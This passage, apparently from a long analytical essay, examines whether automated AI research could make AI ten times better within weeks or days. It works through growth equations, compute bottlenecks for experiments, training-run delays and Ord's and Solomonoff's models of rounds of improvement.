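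| Assumptions | Gain before a tenfold week | Gain before a tenfold day | Time until the tenfold week begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 20,000× | 3 million× | 18.6 months |
| As above, but research starts out 8 times as fast | 100× | 15,000× | 2 months |
| As above, but λ and β are half as large | 900 million× | 2 × 10¹³ × | 35 months |

The second row uses the factor of 8 from Davidson and Houlden. Chan and colleagues' calculation leaves out any immediate speed-up from full automation, but there would probably be some, since millions of automated researchers would join a few thousand people. The bottom row uses a λ of 0.70, which is closer to the usual view of how much extra researchers help. A tenfold improvement within a week would then require nearly nine orders of magnitude of earlier progress. So even if we knew that *r* was above 1, we would know very little about whether AI could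 become ten times better in a week.

Progress would accelerate faster if *r* were higher. Eth and Davidson give an example, corresponding to an *r* of 3, in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month and each later one takes 63 per cent as long as the one before, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If this continued, the next tenfold gain would take a week once the total gain had reached about 30-fold, and a day once it had reached about 500-fold, all within three months. An *r* of 3 is inside the 90 per cent interval for language models, but close to its upper end.

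Eth and Davidson also work through a case where *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling again takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. AI software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year, so research can speed up a great deal even if it doesn't keep accelerating.

### Can unlimited researchers work at once?

Economists developed the growth equation for economies and industries that grow by a few per cent a year, and nobody has tested it on growth close to a tenfold gain in a week. The equation also puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it implies that a large enough workforce could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some ideas depend on earlier results.

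The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version of the equation that includes such a limit. In his version, the value of extra researchers depends on how good the software already is, so suddenly adding many researchers can't improve it enormously right away. Suppose that even an unlimited workforce could do no better than double software quality every month. A tenfold gain would then take 3.3 months, whatever the value of *r*. For the same gain to happen within a week, the fastest possible doubling would have to take about two days. It would have to take about seven hours for the gain to happen within a day, and about 18 seconds for it to happen within a minute.

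The main reply is that better software can also shorten the waiting. A company can use an efficiency gain to run its AI researchers faster instead of running more of them, which helps with work that has to be done in sequence. Eth and Davidson add that more efficient algorithms shorten training runs and experiments, so the limit could move as AI improves. However, Ord shows that growth can only head towards infinity at a fixed date if the time for each round of improvement rapidly approaches zero, which would mean moving the limit a very long way.

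But a single tenfold gain doesn't require infinite growth. Trammell's objection is very strong against the last row of the table, where the gain takes a minute, but much weaker against a gain that takes several weeks.

### A forecast with a speed limit

Davidson and Houlden built a model that addresses some of these problems. It starts when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives the company 900 times as much research labour. Compute stays fixed, and because experiments also need compute, extra labour has less effect in this model than in the simple equation.

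Davidson and Houlden estimate that 900 times the labour would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They drew on a survey in which five AI researchers estimated that automation on this scale would make overall AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of 5. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to compute, so a fivefold speed-up of the total requires software progress to be ten times as fast. When the researchers estimated the gains from separate sources, such as fewer bugs and better use of small experiments, the average was higher and implied a 28-fold speed-up of software progress.

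They chose a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*, with a median of 1.2, after adjusting for limited compute and for AI getting smarter. The model also has a limit on how good software can get. Each doubling lowers *r* by the same amount, until *r* reaches zero at the limit and progress stops.

This gradual decline can end the acceleration long before progress reaches the limit. Suppose *r* starts at 1.2 and the limit is ten orders of magnitude away, or about 33 doublings. After five or six doublings, a gain of less than fiftyfold, *r* has dropped below 1 and progress begins to slow. The acceleration before then is also mild, with each doubling at first taking only 3 or 4 per cent less time than the one before. This assumes an exponent of about 0.3 on labour, which reproduces the eightfold speed-up from 900 times the labour. In a typical run of the model, most of the speed comes from the initial boost,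 and the feedback mainly sustains it.

Even so, the initial boost partly supports the claim about weeks. Davidson and Houlden assume that software quality recently doubled every three months. With no further acceleration, a tenfold gain would take 38 days at 8 times that pace and nine or ten days at 32 times.

They then ran many simulations, drawing the inputs at random from their ranges each time, and counted how often AI progress became very fast. They measured progress in years at the recent rate, counting both compute and software. One such year is worth roughly a tenfold gain in effective compute. The last column converts their results into the average time each tenfold gain would take.

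| Result of the simulation | Probability | Time for each tenfold gain, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years of progress or more within 1 year | about 60% | 4 months |
| 10 years or more within 1 year | about 20% | 5 weeks |
| 3 years or more within 4 months | about 40% | 6 weeks |
| 10 years or more within 4 months | about 10% | 12 days |

The bottom row is the closest to the claim that AI could become ten times better within days. It requires ten tenfold gains in a row, averaging 12 days each, and it happened in about a tenth of the simulations. A single gain that fast would be easier to reach than ten, so the table somewhat understates the chance of a single gain. A year at 30 times the recent rate would require about 30 orders of magnitude of improvement, which Davidson and Houlden consider out of reach without a radically new approach to AI.

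They call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and put little faith in the exact numbers, because the probabilities depend on ranges they chose partly by guesswork. They also assume that no humans pause the process to check whether the new systems are safe, and that nobody discovers a completely different kind of AI. Dropping the first assumption would slow the progress they forecast. Dropping the second could make it much faster or, if current methods stop working, slower.

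Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast of five or more orders of magnitude in a year fits between the top two rows. He counted five orders of magnitude as a decade of algorithmic progress because he assumed a normal rate of half an order of magnitude a year. At Epoch AI's best guess of one order of magnitude a year, five orders of magnitude would be five years of progress.

### Is the loop strong enough today?

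The forecasts so far begin with full automation, but people still do part of the work in today's AI companies. Is the feedback there already strong enough to keep progress accelerating?

The usual vocabulary doesn't help much with this. As METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out, some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for fully autonomous growth or for growth that is faster than exponential. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Their condition for it is

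return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

Each of the three factors is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimate from past models that a tenfold gain in effective compute adds about 15 points.

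The unknown is how much greater capability would speed up research. Since the return to research is 1, research effort has to grow at least as fast as efficiency, so those 15 points would have to make research at least ten times as productive, or about 15 per cent more productive for each point. For example, switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

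The real figure appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI sped up engineering at all. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9 per cent is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate such gains and because labour is only part of what research needs.

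Ramez Naam, a writer on technology, is more sceptical still. He concludes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" just to sustain itself. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply a much smaller gap, since 15 per cent is only 1.7 times 9 per cent. Most of the disagreement could come from different estimates of how much AI helps researchers now. If AI had made research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive since early 2025, instead of four times, the loop would be 5 to 10 times too weak. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times, so Naam's conclusion is not an extreme reading of the evidence.

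According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam also argues that AI can so far automate only short pieces of the research process, that each further gain in capability should speed up research by less, and that continued progress takes exponentially more money and compute. Smith also reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This is evidence that β is above zero, which nearly everyone already assumes. It is evidence against acceleration only if ideas get harder to find faster than the automated workforce grows.

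A better reply to Naam is that the strength of the loop changes over time. Cunningham and colleagues think it is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 increased research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

The speed-up might rise steeply as AI nears full automation of research. Suppose AI makes some research tasks practically instantaneous and leaves the rest to people. If those tasks make up 75 per cent of the work, research becomes four times as fast. At 90 per cent it becomes ten times as fast, and at 95 per cent 20 times. The last few steps of automation can then matter more than all the earlier ones, and a measurement from 2026 would not capture their effect. The same arithmetic explains why the feedback loop could stay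 weak for a long time if a few tasks remain hard to automate. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but agrees that models still lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity.

Full automation would not guarantee acceleration either. If the effective number of researchers grew in proportion to software quality, as Chan and colleagues assume, whether progress accelerated would depend on the return to research. With Cunningham and colleagues' value of 1, the threshold between speeding up and slowing down, progress would continue at a constant rate. With Ho and Whitfill's central values, it would accelerate. The gap between 1 and 1.2 is small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate.

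### Acceleration that stops

The loop could also be strong enough for a while and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, which would cause "growth spurts". For example, if AI could improve only a process that uses half of the training compute, making that process a million times more efficient would not quite double the overall efficiency of training.

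Some components also have little room to improve. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most double its speed on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a computer can easily check an improvement, as with the efficiency of running a finished model, and least with new model designs, where a proper test needs a lot of compute. A burst of progress in running models more efficiently could still be large, since past gains there have been very large. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a model of a given capability fell 9- to 900-fold a year, and they attribute a substantial part of this to better software.

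The claim about weeks needs only one tenfold gain, but improving a single component can provide that only if the component uses at least 90 per cent of the compute. Running models comes closer to that share than AlphaEvolve's kernels did, because a company that spends most of its compute on automated researchers could make nearly all of it more efficient at once. A tenfold gain would give the company ten times as many researchers within weeks, though each would be no better than before.

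## Would a shortage of computing power for experiments stop the search?

A company that suddenly had ten times as many automated researchers would still have to test their ideas on the chips it already owned. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this limit as one of the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Beyond some point, more thinking might not speed up progress without more compute for experiments.

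Chan and colleagues estimate that one company could run about 20 million automated researchers. If it also set aside 100,000 chips for their experiments, 200 researchers would share each chip, and each would get it for about seven minutes a day, long enough for one of Karpathy's five-minute runs. A company with 2,000 human researchers could give each of them 50 of those chips around the clock. Both groups would have the same total chip time, so the strength of the objection depends on how much more the 20 million could learn from it.

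### Can researchers replace chips?

Economists have a number for this, the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per researcher when researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute. If σ is high, the company can easily use one in place of the other. If σ is near zero, it needs both in almost fixed proportions, as a recipe needs flour and eggs. For example:

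- To find out why a training program crashes, a company can run it a hundred times with different settings, or have one more researcher read the code.
- To find out whether a new design works at the size of the largest models, somebody has to train a model of about that size, however many researchers are waiting.

The usual formula for combining the two is

research effort = (½ × *K*^*p* + ½ × *L*^*p*)^(1/*p*), with *p* = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

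where *K* is compute for experiments and *L* is research labour, both measured as multiples of today's amounts. The halves give them equal weight at the start. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*. The table keeps *K* at 1 and increases only the labour.

| σ | Research effort with 900 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× |
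| 0.8 | 8× | 16× |
| 0.9 | 16× | 512× |
| 1 | 30× | no limit |
| 2 | 240× | no limit |

If σ is below 1, adding researchers alone can raise research effort only up to a limit. That limit is very low when σ is 0.5 but quite high when it is 0.9, so it matters how far below 1 σ is. Davidson and Houlden's median guess is that 900 times the labour would make software progress 8 times as fast. If progress is proportional to effort, that matches a σ of about 0.8. Their full range, from 2 to 32 times as fast, corresponds to a σ between about 0.5 and just over 1.

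Equal weights probably overstate the importance of labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute is given a weight of two thirds, the ceiling at a σ of 0.8 falls from 16 to 5.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions for progress to keep accelerating at different values of σ. If σ is above 1, *r* has to be above 1, which is the familiar condition. If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's weight has to be above 1. With a weight of one third, *r* would have to exceed 3, while the central estimates that Chan and colleagues use are 1.2 to 1.9. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human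 researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

### Two estimates that point in opposite directions

Whitfill and Wu also made a first estimate of σ at leading AI companies. They assumed that a company keeps its costs down by using more of whatever gets cheaper. If compute becomes cheaper relative to labour and companies respond by sharply raising compute per employee, the two must be fairly interchangeable. In their equation, σ is the slope:

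ln(research compute ÷ employees) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. The 27 observations each cover one company in one year. Headcounts came from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Wages came from company accounts where available, and otherwise from sources such as job adverts and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu based the price of compute on the rental price of the chips each company was probably using. The weakest figure is research compute, which companies rarely disclose. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

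The first version of the equation counts raw compute and gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. As the price of compute fell sharply relative to wages, companies used far more of it per employee. On this estimate, a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion.

The second version counts experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, measuring their number as research compute divided by training compute. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow values below zero, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

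The two versions differ because a calculation got cheaper while a large experiment got more expensive. If the price of a calculation falls to a tenth but the largest models need 100 times as many calculations, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much as before. Companies kept paying for such experiments even as the price rose faster than wages, which suggests that researchers could not replace the experiments.

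I would not put much weight on the second estimate, however, because the assumption about research compute nearly decides it.

If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of full-size experiments never changes in the data. The equation can then only measure whether AI companies employed fewer people as labour became relatively more expensive. They did not, because they were growing fast throughout. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be "badly wrong" for the same reason.

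The first estimate is also uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but this change takes σ from above the threshold of 1 to below it.

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, reviewed the evidence in September 2026. They called these findings inconclusive and listed no newer estimate. They suggest that AI companies randomly vary how much labour and compute research teams get, then compare the results. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

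### Why better algorithms may not free up experiments

More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power that experiments need, but whether this would end the shortage depends on how large the experiments have to be.

Suppose a company has 10²⁶ calculations to use on experiments and trains its largest model with 10²⁵. That is enough for ten experiments at full size. A discovery then makes training ten times as efficient. The company could now match its old model with 10²⁴ calculations and run 100 experiments of that size. But it will want to use the discovery to train a better model with the full 10²⁵, and it can still run only ten experiments of that size. Whitfill and Wu point out that the gain applies equally to research and to training, so the ratio between them stays the same.

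In the past, companies had to keep buying chips just to run the same number of full-size experiments, because their largest models kept growing. With a fixed stock of chips, the computing power used by the largest models would stop growing, so the number of full-size experiments would stay constant instead of falling. Progress could still speed up if researchers learned more from each experiment, or if the same number of experiments taught them enough.

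More efficient inference frees up some chips for experiments, because the automated researchers run on chips too. If they take up half of the company's research compute and become ten times as efficient, the same workforce needs only 5 per cent, and the share left for experiments rises from 50 to 95 per cent. But even if the researchers needed no compute, the company could only double its experiments this way.

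### How companies divide their compute

Experiments already use much more compute than the training runs that produce finished models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public.

| Company and period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
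|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went on experiments, artificial training data, models the companies never released and other research. OpenAI spent about nine times as much on these as on final runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed a third as much. The two figures probably count different things as training. This difference wouldn't affect the estimates of σ if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

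Cunningham and colleagues say there are no public figures for the share of research spending that goes on running AI agents. That share was probably tiny until recently. The 100-fold rise mentioned earlier, reported in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), means that coding models can't have used more than 1 per cent of research compute six months before. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth over $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that the highest figure had reached $23,000 a day by November. That would rent 320 to 640 chips for a day at the prices Denain and Wu assume. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices, but its agents are starting to compete with experiments for chips.

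An episode in August 2026 suggests that useful experiments were already waiting for compute. OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on that class of model fell by 59 per cent within a week. Researchers quickly moved other work onto the freed chips, making up for about 85 per cent of the drop. OpenAI did not measure how valuable the replacement work was. It found that each researcher running experiments ran more of them in August than in any month since January 2025, but the company's compute had also grown a lot, so this doesn't show that labour had replaced chips.

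### Learning more from the same chips

The most powerful way around the shortage would be to predict large-scale results from small runs. If researchers could rely on experiments a thousandth of the full size, they could run 1,000 times as many. The imaginary cluster from earlier, which needs three days for one test at 10²⁵ calculations, could run about 350 tests a day at 10²². Chan and colleagues cite the scaling rules of 2020 and 2022 as evidence that people can already extrapolate from very small runs. But the 2020 rule was wrong about large models, and the transformer's advantage was much smaller in small runs than in large ones.

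Whitfill and Wu argue that the ability to extrapolate affects whether progress keeps accelerating only if AI systems keep getting better at it, because a fixed ability multiplies the number of useful experiments just once. But one large improvement in extrapolation might be enough for a single tenfold gain.

Researchers could also choose their experiments better. In an Anthropic test that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers in 64 per cent of cases, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. *TasteVal* found that the best model needed less than half as much compute as experts on small tasks. The savings are limited because better choices can at most eliminate every failure. If one experiment in 35 helps, as in Karpathy's run, perfect choices would produce 35 times as many successes of the same kind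 from the same number of experiments.

Companies that copy the leaders should need fewer experiments, because they can learn from others which ideas work. Of two such Chinese companies, MiniMax spent a larger share of its compute on final training runs than OpenAI did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few for a firm conclusion. MiniMax and Z.ai still spent several times as much on other research as on final runs, so knowing roughly what works had not made experiments unnecessary.

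Stopping bad runs early would save compute, even if nobody could predict which experiments would fail. Suppose nine experiments in ten are useless. If an AI agent stopped each of those halfway through, the same chips could handle 1.8 times as many experiments. If it stopped them after a tenth of the time, they could handle 5.3 times as many. Udinmwen reports that agents at OpenAI succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved checking on training runs. That figure doesn't measure how much compute they saved, and noticing that a run has broken is easier than recognising that an idea will never work. An agent that stopped runs too soon would also discard ideas that start slowly but do better later.

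Many experiments fail because of a mistake in the code. Denain and Wu note that failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs all leave chips idle. OpenAI reports that GPT‑5.6 Sol scored 68.3 per cent on its internal test of debugging research systems, against 50 per cent for GPT‑5.5. Attendance fell in 2026 at several teams' sessions for helping colleagues with broken experiments, and OpenAI says one team stopped holding them. However, Chan and colleagues point out that even GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced people can complete. Nobody has published the share of experiment compute that bugs waste. If it were half, catching every bug beforehand would double the number of useful experiments.

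Some discoveries need no training experiment. A faster program for running a trained model only has to produce the same answers in less time, which a computer can check quickly. OpenAI made GPT‑5.6 more efficient to run with better caching, faster kernels and similar changes, and GPT‑5.6 Sol made several of these improvements autonomously. Agents still fail at much of this work. Udinmwen reports a failure rate of 75 per cent on complex inference code. These gains also would not make each automated researcher more capable.

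### A tenfold gain in a week or a faster year

At their current rate, companies with a fixed stock of chips would take 15 months to make a tenfold gain. Doing it in a week would require about 65 times as much progress from each hour of computing. Suppose better choices multiplied that progress by 2.3, stopping runs halfway by 1.8 and catching bugs by 2. Together they would multiply it by about 8, cutting the time to eight weeks. Only the 2.3 was measured, on tasks small enough for one chip. Getting down to one week would take another factor of 8, most plausibly from trusting much smaller experiments.

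The formula for σ leads to a similar conclusion. If σ is 0.8 and the weights are equal, even unlimited researchers could make progress only 16 times as fast, so a tenfold gain would take at least four weeks. Achieving that gain within a week would require a σ of at least about 0.86 with unlimited labour, or nearly 1.2 with 900 times today's labour. Making progress three times as fast for a year would require a σ of only about 0.6 with unlimited labour.

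A year also gives companies time to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, which means it more than triples in a year but grows only about 2 per cent in a week. The imaginary cluster could complete more than 120 full-size tests in a year, but only two in a week. A jump within days would therefore have to come from discoveries that developers can trust with almost no full-size testing, or from a method like the one Byrnes expects, which needs so little compute that developers could easily run full-size tests.

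## How short can one round of improvement become?

Suppose an automated search discovers a training method ten times as efficient as the old one. The AIs running the search don't immediately become more capable, because they were trained with the old method. The discovery helps them find the next one only after somebody has built it into a working system. That step can take anywhere from seconds to years, and its length largely determines whether a chain of discoveries takes days or months.

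Faster research can't by itself remove the delay caused by training. A round might consist of 12 months of research followed by a three-month training run. If automation makes the research 100 times as fast, it takes less than four days, but the training run still takes three months. The whole round is then only about five times as fast, and training takes up nearly all of it instead of a fifth.

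### Discoveries that work at once and discoveries that wait

| Discovery | What has to happen before it helps | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| A better prompt, tool or scaffold | Change the program around the model | Seconds to hours |
| Faster inference code | Test it and restart the running copies | Minutes to hours |
| A better post-training method | Train the existing model further | Days to weeks |
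| A better pretraining method | Train a new base model, then post-train it | Months |
| A new kind of chip-making machine | Build the machines, then make the chips | Years to decades |

Ord's examples range from scaffolds, which an AI can redesign in seconds, to a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology, which could take decades. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, adds quantization to the changes that need no retraining. Quantization stores a model's parameters less precisely so that the model runs faster.

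There are measured times for the slower kinds of discovery. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports how long each stage took for an open language model with 32 billion parameters. The work lasted about 56 days on up to 1,024 chips: 44.5 days for the main pretraining stage, 2.5 for two shorter stages that completed the base model, and nine for post-training. These figures include crashes and restarts but very little research, because the team was mostly applying a recipe it had already chosen. Post-training can also take longer if developers want more from it. The team later extended the reinforcement learning and released a better version.

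The largest models take longer to train, three months or more according to Chan and colleagues. Epoch AI found that training times grew by a factor of about 1.4 each year across 38 leading language models released since 2020.

A discovery could be big without requiring a new pretraining run. Reasoning training, which may have been worth a tenfold gain on some tests, is a form of post-training, so a similar discovery today could be used in a working system within weeks. A tenfold gain from a new model design would have to wait until a new base model was trained.

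### What the growth equation leaves out

Most forecasts rely on a growth equation in which software improves continuously and each tiny improvement immediately adds to the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues also model progress as continuous. Ord objects that real feedback loops move in steps.

Ord compares repeated rounds of AI improvement to the howl of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, each increase in volume takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone, so the sound gets louder in steps of that length. These steps are so short that a continuous equation describes the sound well enough, but in AI research one step can last months.

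The length of a step is the generation time, a term Ord borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. To see what difference it makes, take an aggressive growth rule, with time measured in months and capability *A* starting at 1:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*²

The solution is *A* = 1 ÷ (1 − *t*), which reaches infinity after one month. Now apply the same rule in monthly rounds, so that each system adds the square of its own capability to its successor:

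next *A* = *A* + *A*²

| Months | Continuous growth | Monthly rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | infinity | 2 |
| 2 | – | 6 |
| 3 | – | 42 |
| 4 | – | 1,806 |
| 5 | – | 3.3 million |

The version with rounds has only doubled when the continuous version reaches infinity. It then grows extremely fast, but it never becomes infinite, because a finite number of finite steps can't add up to infinity.

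Most forecasts quote doubling times, which don't show the difference. In the fifth month of this example, capability rises about 1,800-fold, an average doubling time of less than three days. But the system in use on day 29 of that month is no better than the one in use on day 1.

This also affects how to interpret early signs of acceleration. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If that pattern continued, the measure would grow faster than exponentially but never become infinite, whereas the usual equation would treat it as growing towards infinity at a fixed date.

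### When could growth reach infinity?

Ord proves exactly what growth in rounds needs to reach infinity by a finite date. If *T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃ and so on are the lengths of the rounds, and *G*₁, *G*₂, *G*₃ and so on are the amounts they add to capability, it happens if and only if:

- *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … adds up to a finite time;
- *G*₁ + *G*₂ + *G*₃ + … grows beyond every limit.

Capability passes every finite level by a fixed date if the times taken by successive rounds have a finite sum and the gains from those rounds do not. Both conditions are necessary. If the times don't have a finite sum, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. If the gains have a finite sum, capability stays below a finite limit even after infinitely many rounds.

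Suppose the first round takes half a year, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. The tenth round would take under nine hours and the twentieth about 30 seconds. Since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, infinitely many rounds would fit into one year. Even if each round added only the same small amount of capability, the total would grow without limit within that year.

If every round took half a year instead, only two would fit into the year, so capability would stay finite however much each round added. Capability would also stay finite over any fixed period if the rounds got shorter too slowly. For example, if they lasted one year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, they would become as short as anyone likes, but their total length would grow without limit.

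Suppose the rounds halve in length as before, but none can take less than a week. The fifth round takes 11 days, and every later one takes a week. If each round doubles capability, every tenfold gain from then on takes a little over three weeks on average.

The theorem is much less informative about how fast capability grows before infinity, which is what a claim about weeks or days needs. Two of Ord's own examples show this when worked through with numbers. Both start with a capability of 1 and a first round of one month:

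- Round *n* takes 1/*n* months and multiplies capability *A* by 2^*A*. The rounds shorten too slowly, so this process never reaches infinity at a finite date.
- Round *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 months and adds only 1/*n* to capability. The rounds shorten just fast enough, so this process does reach infinity.

After three rounds, which take about 1.8 months in both cases, capability is 2,048 in the process that never reaches infinity and 2.8 in the one that reaches it after more than eight years. Showing that growth can't be infinite therefore doesn't rule out a tenfold gain.

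### Solomonoff's model of 1985

The idea that each round could halve the length of the next goes back to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, who applied it to hardware in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). The cost of computing was then halving about every four years. Solomonoff reasoned that once machines could do as much research as all human computer scientists together, the research community would be twice as large and the cost would halve in two years instead.

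Two equations turn this into a feedback loop:

d*c*/d*t* = *R* × *x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = 0.1733 × *c*

Here *c* is the size of the research community (people and machines), *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Both *c* and *x* start at 1. The constant 0.1733 is ln 2 ÷ 4, so *x* doubles every four years as long as *c* stays at 1. As computing gets cheaper, each dollar buys more artificial researchers, and they make computing cheaper still.

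With *R* at 1, a year's spending at the starting prices would buy machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff calculated that *c* would then reach infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending, it would take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years. Solomonoff did not expect a literal infinity, and warned that such results usually mean the equations have broken down. He instead predicted growth of at least a hundredfold over the 11 years.

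In Ord's simplified version, faster computers also make the artificial researchers faster. If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the speed need not double each time. Infinitely many generations of machines still fit into a finite time if the *n*th generation is *n*² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only *n* times as fast.

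If AI improves through better chips, each round of improvement has to wait for factories to make them. Software improvements avoid that delay, but each round still has to wait for a training run to finish.

### The course Ord considers plausible

Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds of improvement can become arbitrarily short. Each kind of improvement probably takes some minimum time, however intelligent the AI is. Rounds that take seconds, such as redesigning a scaffold, improve only a small part of what makes AI better at research. If the rest stayed the same, these rounds would probably soon stop producing improvements.

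If each round multiplies capability by about the same factor, an intelligence explosion could go through four phases. Progress is exponential at first, at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but at a pace set by machines. Finally, growth levels off as the possible improvements run out. Ord points out that it could level off far below the limits of intelligence, for example because neural networks, silicon chips or the available training data limit progress.

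How fast the third phase would be depends on both the shortest possible round and the gain in each one:

| Shortest round | Tenfold gain if each round adds 10 per cent | If each round doubles capability | If each round multiplies it by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 6 years | 10 months | 90 days |
| 30 days | 2 years | 3 months | 30 days |
| 7 days | 5½ months | 23 days | 7 days |
| 1 day | 24 days | 3 days | 1 day |

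The last column matters because a minimum round time limits how often improvements can feed back into research, but not how much each one adds. Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm, which might go from unimpressive to superhuman in a training run of a couple of weeks, would produce a large jump within a single round.

Many ordinary discoveries could also accumulate in one round, because the search doesn't have to stop while a model trains. Suppose AI systems make software progress ten times as fast as today. During a 90-day training run, they would make 30 months' worth of progress at the present rate, or two tenfold gains. The developers could put all of it into the next run. The discoveries would take 90 days to find and another 90 to build into a model, so the hundredfold improvement would take about six months, though to outsiders it would seem to happen on the day the second run ended.

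Ord also warns against taking comfort from the theorem. If automation made AI research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would still bring a decade's worth of progress.

### Shorter runs or better models?

In Forethought's analysis of the feedback loop, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson point out that developers can use an efficiency gain to shorten the next training run, to make the next model better, or to do some of both. If a run takes two months and efficiency improves 30-fold, developers could cut the next run to 20 days and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. Eth and Davidson argue that if every run is somewhat shorter than the last, the runs could eventually approach zero length, so training time would probably delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it.

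To fit a 90-day training run into a week on the same chips, developers would need to reach the same capability with 7/90 of the calculations. That requires algorithms about 13 times as efficient (90 ÷ 7). The whole gain would go to shortening the run, so the new model would be no more capable than the old one.

| New length of a 90-day run | Gain needed for an equally capable model | Gain needed for ten times the effective compute |
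|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3× | 30× |
| 7 days | 13× | 130× |
| 1 day | 90× | 900× |

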